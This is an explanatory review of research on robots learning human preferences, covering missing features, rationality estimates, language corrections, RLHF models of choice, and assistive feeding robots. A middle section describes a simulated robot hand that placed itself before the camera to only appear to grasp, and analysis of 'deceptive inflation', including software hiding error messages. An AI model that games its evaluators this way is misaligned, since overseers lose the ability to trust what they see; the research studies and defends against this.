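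In the cup example, suppose the user moves her laptop between questions, so that she answers A, B, A, B. The software considers four explanations, each combining a preference for distance or speed with a β of 3 or 0. If β is 3, either preference gives two of her answers a probability of 95% and the other two 5%, and the product of the four is about 0.002. If β is 0, every answer has a probability of 50%, and the product is 0.0625. If the four explanations started out equally probable, the software now assigns a probability of 97% to β = 0. It has learned almost nothing about distance or speed, which is correct, because she doesn't care about either.

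With β fixed at 3, the estimate for "values distance" would have swung between 95% and 50% with each answer, so a robot acting on it would have kept changing its behaviour for no good reason. When β is low but not zero, the software still learns a little. At β = 0.1, for example, an answer for A raises the estimate only from 50% to 52.5%.

A single physical correction can lower the estimate of β. Suppose the user guides the arm by hand around the laptop without much change in its speed or its distance from her body. Caring about speed or distance would give her little reason to do this, so the push is improbable under both hypotheses unless β is low. If β is fixed at a high value, the software may treat an accidental change of a few centimetres in the arm's distance from her as the purpose of the push. The step that Losey and colleagues use to reduce unintended learning would not solve this,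 because it selects the intended change from features the robot already has.

Estimating β does not help with the user whose laptop stays in one place. Her three answers for A fit "values distance" very well, so the same calculation assigns a 78% probability to β = 3, and more than 99% after ten such answers. The method detects a missing feature only when the person's behaviour does not fit the known features. Somebody has to change the scene to expose a coincidence like this one.

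A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, or that the person is tired or careless. Asking the same question again can help tell these apart. A careless person may well change her answer, while someone with a strong preference that the robot cannot represent will usually repeat hers, as long as the laptop is in the same place. Tired or careless users need easier questions or a break, but representing the missing preference requires adding a feature to the robot's model.

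### Adding the missing feature

A person who knows which feature is missing can teach it to the robot before teaching the task. Mehta and Losey tested a method of this kind, developed by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, in their UR10 simulation. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations of each missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs for the task. The network still did better whenever a feature was missing, although Mehta and Losey designed the network and the test involved no real users.

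Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn the missing feature from ordinary comparisons. They used a driving simulation whose engineers had supplied four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, and a small neural network learned a fifth feature for each driver to help predict that driver's answers. On 75 further comparisons, the fifth feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The four original features had already predicted the remaining driver's choices better than any other driver's.

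The drivers did not have to name or even notice what was missing, but 100 comparisons are a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a robot. The new feature combined quantities that the engineers already measured, such as speed and the distance to the other car. The same approach could not find a feature involving the laptop unless the arm recorded where the laptop was. Since the software built every trajectory to score well under some weighting of the original four features, drivers were unlikely to see behaviour that would score well only if a missing feature were counted. Bıyık's mini-golf robot had a similar problem because it never showed people most of the shots it could make.

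People setting up a new robot often try things out, and *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) uses these trials to learn features. Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot, to show, for example, that it was searching for an item or had found one. They could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements and test any of them on the robot. The software sorted the options on the screen into those a person had tested and those they had ignored. It then learned features that made two options from the same group more similar than two from different groups.

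Exploring took little effort per item. Participants tested an average of 73 behaviours each and spent about nine seconds on each one, whereas choosing a favourite from three options on a separate screen took 27 seconds. Participants wanted to explore anyway, but giving ten demonstrations of a feature, as in the UR10 simulation, would be an extra chore for a real user.

To test the features, Dennler and colleagues had 42 new people rank sets of five behaviours, then used part of each person's rankings to predict the rest. For videos and sounds, the best predictions came from features that combined the exploration data with a standard technique for compressing recordings. For head movements, a network with random, untrained settings did as well as the best trained one. They also measured how quickly a simple weighted sum of the features converged on each person's favourite. Methods that used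 exploration data came first in 13 of these 15 tests, but three of the seven methods used that data, and none of them won every test.

The 42 people got features based on what 25 other people had found interesting. Dennler and colleagues note that participants often explored behaviours that seemed unrelated to their own preferences, but these explorations still helped to predict what others liked. A new user therefore benefits from what other people explored, though she may still care about something none of them looked into. The method also needs summaries that people can judge at a glance. A still frame from a video works well enough, but Dennler and colleagues expect the movements of a robot arm with many joints to be harder to summarise.

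### Telling the robot what is missing

The user with the laptop could tell the robot what bothers her. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which typed corrections change the robot's list of features. If she types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover her complaint. If they don't, it writes code to measure a new one, such as distance from the laptop. It then looks for a broader purpose behind the correction and may widen the feature to cover all electronic devices. It also removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. This approach suits both kinds of input, because a sentence can name a feature that a demonstration only suggests.

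In a simple simulation of a robot crossing a grid, the researchers compared FLEX with a system that could only add features. They tested both on seven kinds of error in the feature list and scored the routes from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). FLEX scored at least 0.91 on all seven. The other system scored 1 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the robot needed a broader version of a feature it already had.

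Twelve people then used FLEX and two simpler systems to correct a simulated arm, such as one carrying coffee past a laptop and a phone. One of the simpler systems could only add features, and participants rated FLEX significantly higher than it on task performance, understanding of their intentions and avoidance of unintended consequences. The other started with a long list of features and could only remove them, and participants rated FLEX significantly higher than it only on understanding their intentions. The researchers kept participants away from the physical arm for safety, because some of the simpler systems produced erratic movements. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

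But in this study the researchers, not the participants, decided in advance what each robot should avoid. They also showed participants the ideal trajectory next to the robot's current one, so the study tested whether people could describe a difference they could see. A user at home has no ideal trajectory to look at, and she may be as unaware of what bothers her as most passengers were in the steering study by Haselberger and colleagues.

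FLEX also relies on the language model's general knowledge of what people want. Its designers acknowledge that this works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones, which are the preferences a personalised robot most needs to learn. A user may complain when the robot carries a cup above her laptop, because the laptop holds the only copy of her thesis, but not mind a cup above her old phone. If the system widens her complaint to all electronics, it attributes to her a preference she doesn't have. FLEX also ignores what the user says about how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away" will not by itself increase the weight on distance.

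### The moment when a person steps in

A user who cannot say what is wrong may still reach out and stop the arm. Most software learns only from what she does next. Wang's software also learns from when she intervened, assuming she thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse until then. It turns both into comparisons, ranking each moment before the intervention above the one that followed it, and the corrected motion above the one the robot had planned.

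The data came from 120 people who had supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. Wang used 876 of their corrections to test whether the software could infer where a person wanted the object to go and how many seconds remained before she would intervene. The motion after the intervention was especially useful for inferring the goal, and the behaviour before it was best for predicting the intervention. A version that used both did well on each task, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

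With this approach, the user only has to supervise the robot and intervene as she normally would. But Wang analysed recordings, and no robot has yet changed its behaviour as a result. The software also used a fixed set of features describing how the arm moved and how far it had progressed towards the goal. If a user always stops the arm just before it reaches her laptop, such software may learn to predict when she will stop it but have no way to represent why. A sudden run of unpredicted interventions could at least prompt the robot to ask her what is wrong.

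Wang's results also show that a complete list of features may not be enough if the formula that combines them is too simple. A weighted sum and a neural network used the same features and learned from the same point-by-point comparisons of the corrected and planned motions. On a measure of error in finding the goal, where 0 is perfect, the weighted sum scored 1.57 and the neural network scored 0.07.

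### Questions that show what the robot has learned

All of these remedies work better if the user knows that something is wrong, but the robot's questions can give her a false impression of what it knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might show one trajectory in which the robot carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another in which it carries them high and never stacks them. A user who sees this will probably conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

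The researchers assume that people judge the robot's knowledge by what varies in its questions. If both trajectories stack the dishes but carry them at different heights, the user will infer that the robot is sure about stacking and unsure about height. In an online survey, 50 people who watched questions chosen on this principle correctly identified which preferences a robot had learned. Habibian and colleagues then added this consideration to the usual score for choosing a question:

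score = information gain + λ × (how strongly the person would believe in what the robot has actually learned)

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. At λ = 0, it asks questions only to learn. When λ is above 0, its questions increasingly serve to show the user what it knows, as the user answers more of them and the robot has less left to learn.

Ten people answered both kinds of question for a Fetch robot that stacked dishes, marked targets and sorted objects. They found the new questions easier to answer and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned their preferences. Some were unsure how to answer when one trajectory got the height right and the other got the stacking right, because the question did not specify which mattered more.

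In a second study, Habibian and colleagues had ten new participants teach the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup they preferred. After twelve purely informative questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. After twelve of the new questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup.

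The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, and could stop as soon as they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six of the new questions, but answered all twelve of the purely informative ones because they never felt confident enough to stop.

Ten people are too few to establish how well this works for users in general, but the result about the cup is encouraging because participants had no other way to see this failure. However, the robot had a feature for the choice of cup and remained uncertain about it, so its questions could reveal that uncertainty. An arm with no feature for laptops cannot represent uncertainty about them, let alone reveal it through questions. After a user chose the distant trajectory three times, the arm would offer her other distant trajectories, and she might reasonably conclude that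 it had learned her preference. She would be more likely to notice the mistake if the robot used different arrangements of the things on her desk to show her what it had learned.

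## A simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp

A robot can also learn the wrong thing because the person judging it cannot see what happened. In an early case, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

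OpenAI does not report how many people judged the hand or how often they mistook its position for a grasp. The case shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how common it was in 2017 or is now.

### Training on short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The robot follows a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward function that fits their choices. The policy then changes to earn more of the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

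The method suits tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot demonstrate or describe in a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip. On eight standard robot tasks, none of which involved grasping, training on 700 human answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to answer.

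A contractor who mistook the hand's position for a grasp would have chosen that clip honestly. But the software recorded her choice as a preference for what the robot had done, so the network learned to reward a hand held in front of an object. Training then pushed the policy to do this more often, especially if holding the hand there was easier than grasping. This can happen even if the software has no concept of being watched and no goal of fooling anyone.

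Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons throughout training because a reward function learned only from early clips could produce strange results. In the game Pong, for example, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on and on. People watching new clips could see this mistake and correct it, but they would have kept approving of the hand because it looked as if it was grasping the object.

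The researchers knew that viewers could not see everything. They removed the standard penalty for large torques (turning forces in the joints) from their robot tasks because people cannot see torque in a video. For a task in which a pendulum could swing out of view, they told contractors to rate a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one they could not see. Contractors relied on this rule to judge what they couldn't see, and the robot would have learned something different if the rule had been different.

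### Choosing by appearance

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the viewer's beliefs to the choice model. They assume that she considers everything that might have happened, given what she saw, and judges the clip by its average reward:

apparent reward = sum of (probability she assigns to each possibility) × (reward of that possibility)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 to her and anything else is worth 0. On camera, a grasp looks the same as a hand held in front of the object, and when she sees either one she is 90% sure that it is a grasp. Both therefore have an apparent reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot's attempts to grasp succeed half the time and she can see the failures, the two policies compare like this:

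| Policy | Average true reward | Average apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the object | 5 | 4.5 |
| Hold the hand in front of it | 0 | 9 |

The software learns from her choices, so it estimates the right-hand column. Asking her more questions makes that estimate more precise but no closer to the true reward. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the viewer, training on unlimited comparisons favors the policy with the highest apparent reward.

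Lang and colleagues call the result in this example deceptive inflation. On average, the learned policy looks better than the truly best policy, and people overestimate it by more. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. The opposite problem, overjustification, can arise when viewers are too sceptical. A hand that has grasped a cup might waste time turning it towards the camera, because viewers would otherwise assume that it had failed. Lang and colleagues prove that if some policies that look best are not truly best, and some truly best policies do not look best, then every policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two problems.

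An obvious solution is to tell the software what the viewer can see and what she believes. This helps, but it may not be enough. In the example, her choices depend on the rewards for a grasp and for a hand in front of the object only through one average:

0.9 × (reward for a grasp) + 0.1 × (reward for a hand in front) = 9

Rewards of 10 and 0 fit this equation, but so do rewards of 0 and 90, which would mean she wants the robot to hold its hand in front of the object and doesn't care whether it grasps it. No number of comparisons from this camera can rule that out. Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations of software that installs programs and can hide its error messages or print needlessly long logs. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the simulated person's beliefs found it three times, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of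 those successes to luck, because the person's choices had not settled which policy was best.

Giving people a better view is more reliable. The white lines helped viewers tell a grasp from a hand in front of the object, and a second camera or a touch sensor in the fingers could do the same. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. But someone first has to suspect that the view is misleading. Collecting more choices from the same viewers would not reveal the problem, because they would keep choosing the fake grasp. Adding a missing feature, as was done for the arm whose software had no information about laptops, would not reveal it either. Even if the software measured contact perfectly, the viewers' choices would not train it to reward contact.

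### Judging results or decisions

Even a viewer who sees everything may judge a clip differently from how the software assumes. Christiano and colleagues assume that she adds up the rewards within the clip, a total known as the partial return. This makes sense for a complete trajectory, but a two-second clip leaves out what happens next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in the clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that those decisions give up compared with the best ones available. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is:

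regret = (best total possible from the start of the clip) − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end)

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1 point. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away:

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Best total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
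| Best total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the summing model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model uses the same choice formula with regret counted as negative reward. At β = 1, it predicts that people will choose the clip of the van driving towards its destination 98% of the time.

The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends with a car speeding towards a wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the summing model ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher.

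*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the software assumes they are adding up rewards. In the van example, the software would have to explain a strong preference between two clips whose true partial returns are equal. It could do so by giving each step towards the destination a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2. With those rewards, the van would still reach this destination. But if the software had attached them to particular streets, the van would keep going to the old address after the customer moved.

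Knox and colleagues identify another problem with the summing model. If the software adds 2 points to every step, so that the van gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the total for every two-step clip rises by 4 and the predicted choices stay the same. But a van that gains points for every step gets the highest total by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all training runs the same length, but many household tasks end when the robot finishes them.

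### What people did with the delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to find out which model describes people better. The participants learned to drive a van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

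They scored each model by its prediction error on answers they had not used to fit it. Guessing 50% every time gave an error of 0.69, the summing model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These errors mean that the regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the answer the person chose, compared with 54% for the summing model. The regret model was only modestly better, and both models left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

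Both models produced a van that drove nearly as well as possible when they had many answers to learn from, but the regret model did so more often when there were few. But the researchers had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help the summing model. Without those clips, it had produced a van that drove worse than one making random moves.

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which the best route was hard to find, and the model still did better. But a person watching a robot arm with seven joints may have much less idea what else it could have done.

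### Goals and mistakes that look the same

Both models assume that people's choices generally reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Software can observe only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

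For example, the user who chose between two ways of handing over a cup picks the distant trajectory 73% of the time. She may value distance and have a β of 1, or she may want the arm close and have a β of −1, meaning that she tends to pick the option she likes less. The two minus signs cancel in the choice formula, so both explanations predict the same probabilities for every comparison. She might also have no preference and choose that way out of habit.

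Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation based on habit is even simpler than a realistic one. It needs little more than a description of what the person does, while a realistic explanation must also describe human biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

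Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the software already has complete information about what the person would do in every situation, so better cameras would not help. They conclude that it also needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or planning, which observation cannot supply. Inferring preferences is still not hopeless. People regularly judge that someone else has made a mistake, and often agree about it, so they must share some of these assumptions. The robots described so far also rely on one, because their software does not allow for a negative β.

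### Learning how people go wrong

One reply is to learn people's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, whose software looks for specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. The usual choice model instead treats errors as random, so software that relies on it will interpret a consistent error as a preference.

Another approach is to study how people choose when their goals are known, then use the results to interpret choices made for unknown reasons. In the van experiment, for example, the researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could check how people turned rewards into answers.

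This approach also assumes that people err in the same way when they pursue their own goals. That may not be true, because someone judging the van can check her answer against a list of prices, while someone deciding how close a robot arm may come to her face has no such list. So these methods replace a crude assumption about human error with a more detailed one. That is a considerable improvement if the details are right, but it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

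### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses the delivery game again to test three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model, instead of changing the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that includes the 2017 work.

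In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. About 40 people took part in each condition, and their answers moved significantly towards whichever model matched the number they saw. This was a test of principle, because a real system cannot display numbers that depend on preferences it hasn't learned yet.

Next, the researchers taught people to calculate either regret or partial return, with ten people in each group and a control group that received no such lesson. Both lessons brought people's answers closer to the corresponding model. Lessons in regret also led to better learned reward functions, but lessons in partial return led to worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse results to the difficulty of using the partial-return model to identify a reward function. When they moved new groups to an unfamiliar game after the lesson, only the partial-return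 lesson had a significant effect on answers. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. In the new game, untrained people's answers still fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial-return model.

The third method changed only the question, and each group had nine people. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the summing model. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant change. In a version of the game that involved chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards the regret model, although the researchers had written the question to favour a different model.

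Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they do not try to change what people want, only how they express it. This is plausible for the reworded question, because "prefer" is ambiguous when a van makes a bad decision and gets lucky, and clearer wording lets people know which meaning the software will assume. The contractors in 2017 were similarly instructed to judge only events they saw in the clip.

However, the experiments can't establish that training leaves people's preferences unchanged, because the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers had told them what everything in the game was worth, and training made their answers reflect those values more accurately.

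When the preference is personal, this kind of teaching could distort the record of it. Suppose an engineer teaches the user with the laptop to compare trajectories by adding up points for distance and speed. Her answers would become more consistent and fit the software's model better, but they would no longer show that she doesn't want a cup above her keyboard. Her wishes wouldn't have changed, but the robot would have less information about them. Because her answers fit the model well, software that estimates β would also fail to detect the missing feature. Long practice at answering this way might eventually change what she wants, but that is a separate question, closer to that of robots that shift their users' preferences over time.

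### Robot training in 2025 and 2026

Some newer training methods no longer add up rewards to explain people's choices. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the probability that a person prefers a trajectory depends on how likely the policy would be to produce it:

P(A over B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy would choose all the actions in trajectory A, and α plays a role similar to β. If π(A) is 0.81, π(B) is 0.09 and α is 1, the formula gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the trajectories people chose. This approach doesn't assume that people add up rewards, and like the regret model, it scores the actions themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe contrastive preference learning, a 2023 policy-learning method derived directly from the regret model.

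Neither method would have prevented the fake grasp. If people choose the clip in which the hand seems to hold the object, training will make that behaviour more likely, with or without a separate reward function. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to a family of methods that don't use a separate reward function, and find the same two problems.

The 2026 car studies by Schwager and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues largely avoid the problem of misleading clips by putting people inside the simulated ride. A driver who presses the pedal because the car is too slow is responding to the speed she experiences rather than to a video, so a camera angle can't hide it from her. She may still miss other things, such as how close the software came to losing track of another car.

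When FLEX guesses the purpose behind a typed complaint, its language model supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Typing is behaviour too, so the system also relies on the assumption that people mean what they type.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step for training people to answer the way a preference model assumes they do. A study of whether this training gives a more accurate record of people's preferences would need participants with preferences of their own, some trained and some not. They would have to judge the resulting robots by using them, because a trained person's judgments of more clips might only show that she remembered the training.

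## Feeding robots and the people they are tested on

A feeding robot is an arm that picks up food on a fork or spoon and carries it to the mouth of someone who cannot feed themselves. Unlike the players of the delivery game, its users have their own preferences, and many have strong views about being fed. For *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (2023), Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues interviewed ten people who rely on others to eat. Interviewees described carers who fed them too fast or offered bites large enough to choke on. Some ate less in company because asking for the next bite interrupted the conversation.

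A robot could let people who cannot feed themselves eat at their own pace, but somebody has to decide how fast the arm moves, how the user gives it commands, when it brings the next bite and how much it does without being told. The right choices may differ between breakfast and a dinner party. They are also hard to find out, because few people need such a robot and many of them cannot easily come to a laboratory. Engineers therefore often test feeding robots on people who can feed themselves.

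### Voice alone, a screen in company

For *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot feeding arm with ten wheelchair users with mobility impairments. The arm stood on a tripod beside each person's own wheelchair, speared pieces of fruit and used a camera on its wrist to find the person's mouth. Participants ate alone and with their carer. In each setting they tried the arm at a slow and a fast speed, and ordered food by voice or on a screen.

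When they ate alone, participants rated voice above the screen for comfort, ease and willingness to use the robot (p < .001). When they ate with others, they rated the screen higher for comfort, ease and information (p < .05), though not for willingness to use the robot. One participant complained that speaking to the robot interrupted the conversation, but another liked being able to give an order and go on talking, and a third found the screen too distracting. Each spoken order had to begin with a wake word and a set phrase, so some of the objection to voice may have been to that format.

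The speed of the arm made no significant difference. Average safety ratings were higher for the fast arm when people ate alone and for the slow arm when they ate with others. Nanavati and colleagues later cited earlier work, apparently this study, as finding that users preferred a slower robot in company, but the ratings don't support so strong a claim.

The result for voice and screen matters for any robot that learns from comparisons. Suppose a user has a β of 1, and voice is worth 2 points more to her than the screen when she eats alone and 2 points less when she has guests. She will choose voice 88% of the time when alone and 12% of the time with guests. A robot that asks her only when she eats alone will learn that she likes voice, and will usually be wrong when she has guests. If it asks equally often in both settings but does not record whether guests are present, she will choose voice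 half the time overall and it will conclude that she has no preference. The robot is missing a feature for company, just as the robot arm was missing one for the laptop.

### How much the robot should decide

The same ten people then tried versions of the robot that left different decisions to them:

| Version | How to spear the food | When to bring it | Angle at the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | User | User | User |
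| Automatic spearing | Robot | User | User |
| Automatic timing | User | Robot | User |
| Automatic angle | User | User | Robot |

In every version the user chose the food and the arm moved by itself, so even "low autonomy" required much less of the user than steering by hand. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without any automation, estimated that eating one piece of fruit with it would take him 45 minutes, whereas the trials here took a minute and a half on average.

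Participants tried the low-autonomy version once and each automatic version twice, once without a mistake and once with a deliberate one. Their ratings of the versions did not differ significantly, and neither did those of eight more people with impairments who watched videos of an actor using the robot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy is not always better, because participants had no preference for partial over low autonomy.

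A study of ten people can easily miss a real preference, so its failure to find a benefit is not evidence that people prefer to decide more themselves. Suppose 70% of all users would choose an automatic version over the low-autonomy one, and ten of them are asked to choose. By the usual standard, the result would be statistically significant only if at least nine chose the same version, and the chance of nine or ten choosing the automatic one is only 15%. Even a five-five split would be compatible with anything from 19% to 81% of all users wanting more automation. The real study used ratings, which carry more information than yes-or-no choices, so it had a somewhat better chance of detecting a preference, but ten people are still very few.

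An average can also hide opposite preferences. One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, then let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another thought automation was better for most things but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after a failure. A compromise between their preferences might not suit either man.

The design also favoured low autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set up the robot so that any method a user picked would succeed, and put mistakes only into the automatic versions, though they acknowledge that people can choose badly too. This experiment also had no fully autonomous version. Participants had used one earlier, while testing voice and screen, and agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort, but they never rated the two side by side.

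The six participants with greater limitations scored the items about autonomy higher than the other four did (p < .03). Those items asked about control over the meal, effort compared with full autonomy, and willingness to use the robot daily, and the comparison averages over all the versions. It therefore doesn't show which version either group preferred, or that people who can move less want more automation. The more limited group also rated the robot as more useful, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with more movement expect more of a robot. As in the driving study by Basu and colleagues, the p-value may overstate the evidence because each person gave several ratings.

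A 2012 study by Kim and colleagues measured performance and satisfaction among users with spinal cord injuries across the full range of control, from steering by hand to full autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the tasks as pushing and reaching, and say the robot made no errors. Satisfaction on such tasks is a poor guide to how much control people would give a robot when a mistake could bring a fork towards their eyes.

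In *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023) asked how the arm should find the plate when the user is not sitting squarely at the table. One experienced user watched simulated videos over Zoom. His first choice was to steer the arm roughly into place and let the software finish, although he would take over again if the software took more than 30 seconds. Karim and colleagues present this as a case study rather than a result about users in general.

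### Ten meals in one home

The same laboratory later tested a feeding robot in everyday rooms and published the results in 2025. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues first had six people with motor impairments each use the robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. Five were ordinary participants, and the sixth was a community researcher, a man with quadriplegia who helped develop the system and co-authored the paper.

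A typical bite took one to almost two and a half minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Most users still felt more independent with the robot than with a carer. Usability scores, converted into school grades, ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who can sometimes feed himself using a technique that already does much of what the robot does, so a slow robot is less useful to him. The best interface also depended on the person's body, because users who operated their phones by voice or with a mouth joystick could not do so while chewing.

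The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days, three in his wheelchair and two in bed, and ate ten meals with it. The tilt of the bed, the height of the plate and the position of his laptop kept changing, so he began each meal by checking and adjusting the arm's positions. Light reflecting off his forehead interfered with the face-detection software until a carer put a cap on him.

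What he was doing mattered as much as where he was. He could eat with the robot while watching television, or while a carer did the laundry. Eating while he worked failed because he types by dictation and cannot dictate while chewing. By the end of the week he had changed his mind about that goal and decided that a meal deserved his attention. He enjoyed the robot most at dinner, when nobody was in a hurry. He also said that he would have taken a bite every half hour while working if the researchers had not been waiting for him to finish, so the study changed some of the behaviour it was meant to observe.

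He also wanted different levels of autonomy for different tasks, which a single setting from "manual" to "automatic" could not represent. In poor light he didn't trust the arm to approach his face, so he steered it himself, and he worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth. But when the researchers discussed letting him describe the obstacles around him to the software, he told them, "Totally automate that."

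Nanavati and colleagues sort what changed into five kinds of context: place, company, time of day, activity and food. If each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and ten meals could cover fewer than a third of them. A robot that learned his preferences separately for each combination would need far more meals than that to be useful. Their solution is mostly customisation. The user sees immediately how each new setting will move the arm, and can take over if it goes wrong.

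Customisation is limited to what engineers have built in. The user wanted the arm to approach from below his eyes, but no setting he tried could make it do so. Customising the robot also takes time, and he expected carers to sometimes feed him themselves rather than set it up. The experience of one man who helped to design the system cannot show how common these preferences are, but it does show that a user's preferences can change several times in a week, which a single laboratory session would miss.

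### Learning the timing of bites from other people

In the interviews published in 2023, the most popular way to call for a bite was a button. People were wary of a robot that decided the timing by itself, because they would lose control of it. Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, nevertheless built one that does, using a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone worn against the throat. Twice a second, a neural network uses the latest second of chewing, talking and head movement to predict how long it will be until the next bite. The rule for moving the arm is simple:

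move towards the mouth if (predicted seconds until the next bite) ≤ τ, otherwise stop

The user can adjust τ. If τ is 6 seconds, the arm moves forward when the prediction is 4 seconds and stops when it is 8. A higher τ makes the robot more assertive.

The training data came from 14 people without impairments, with an average age of 26, who sat strapped into a wheelchair to imitate severe paralysis. Six of them moved the arm with a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled the arm, following written guidelines about when a person seemed ready. The data from those eight therefore pairs their chewing and head movements with the researcher's judgment of when they wanted to eat, instead of their own choice.

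When Padmanabha and colleagues tested the network on people it had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average. The improvement is small, but the robot can correct itself every half second, and there are often several acceptable moments for a bite.

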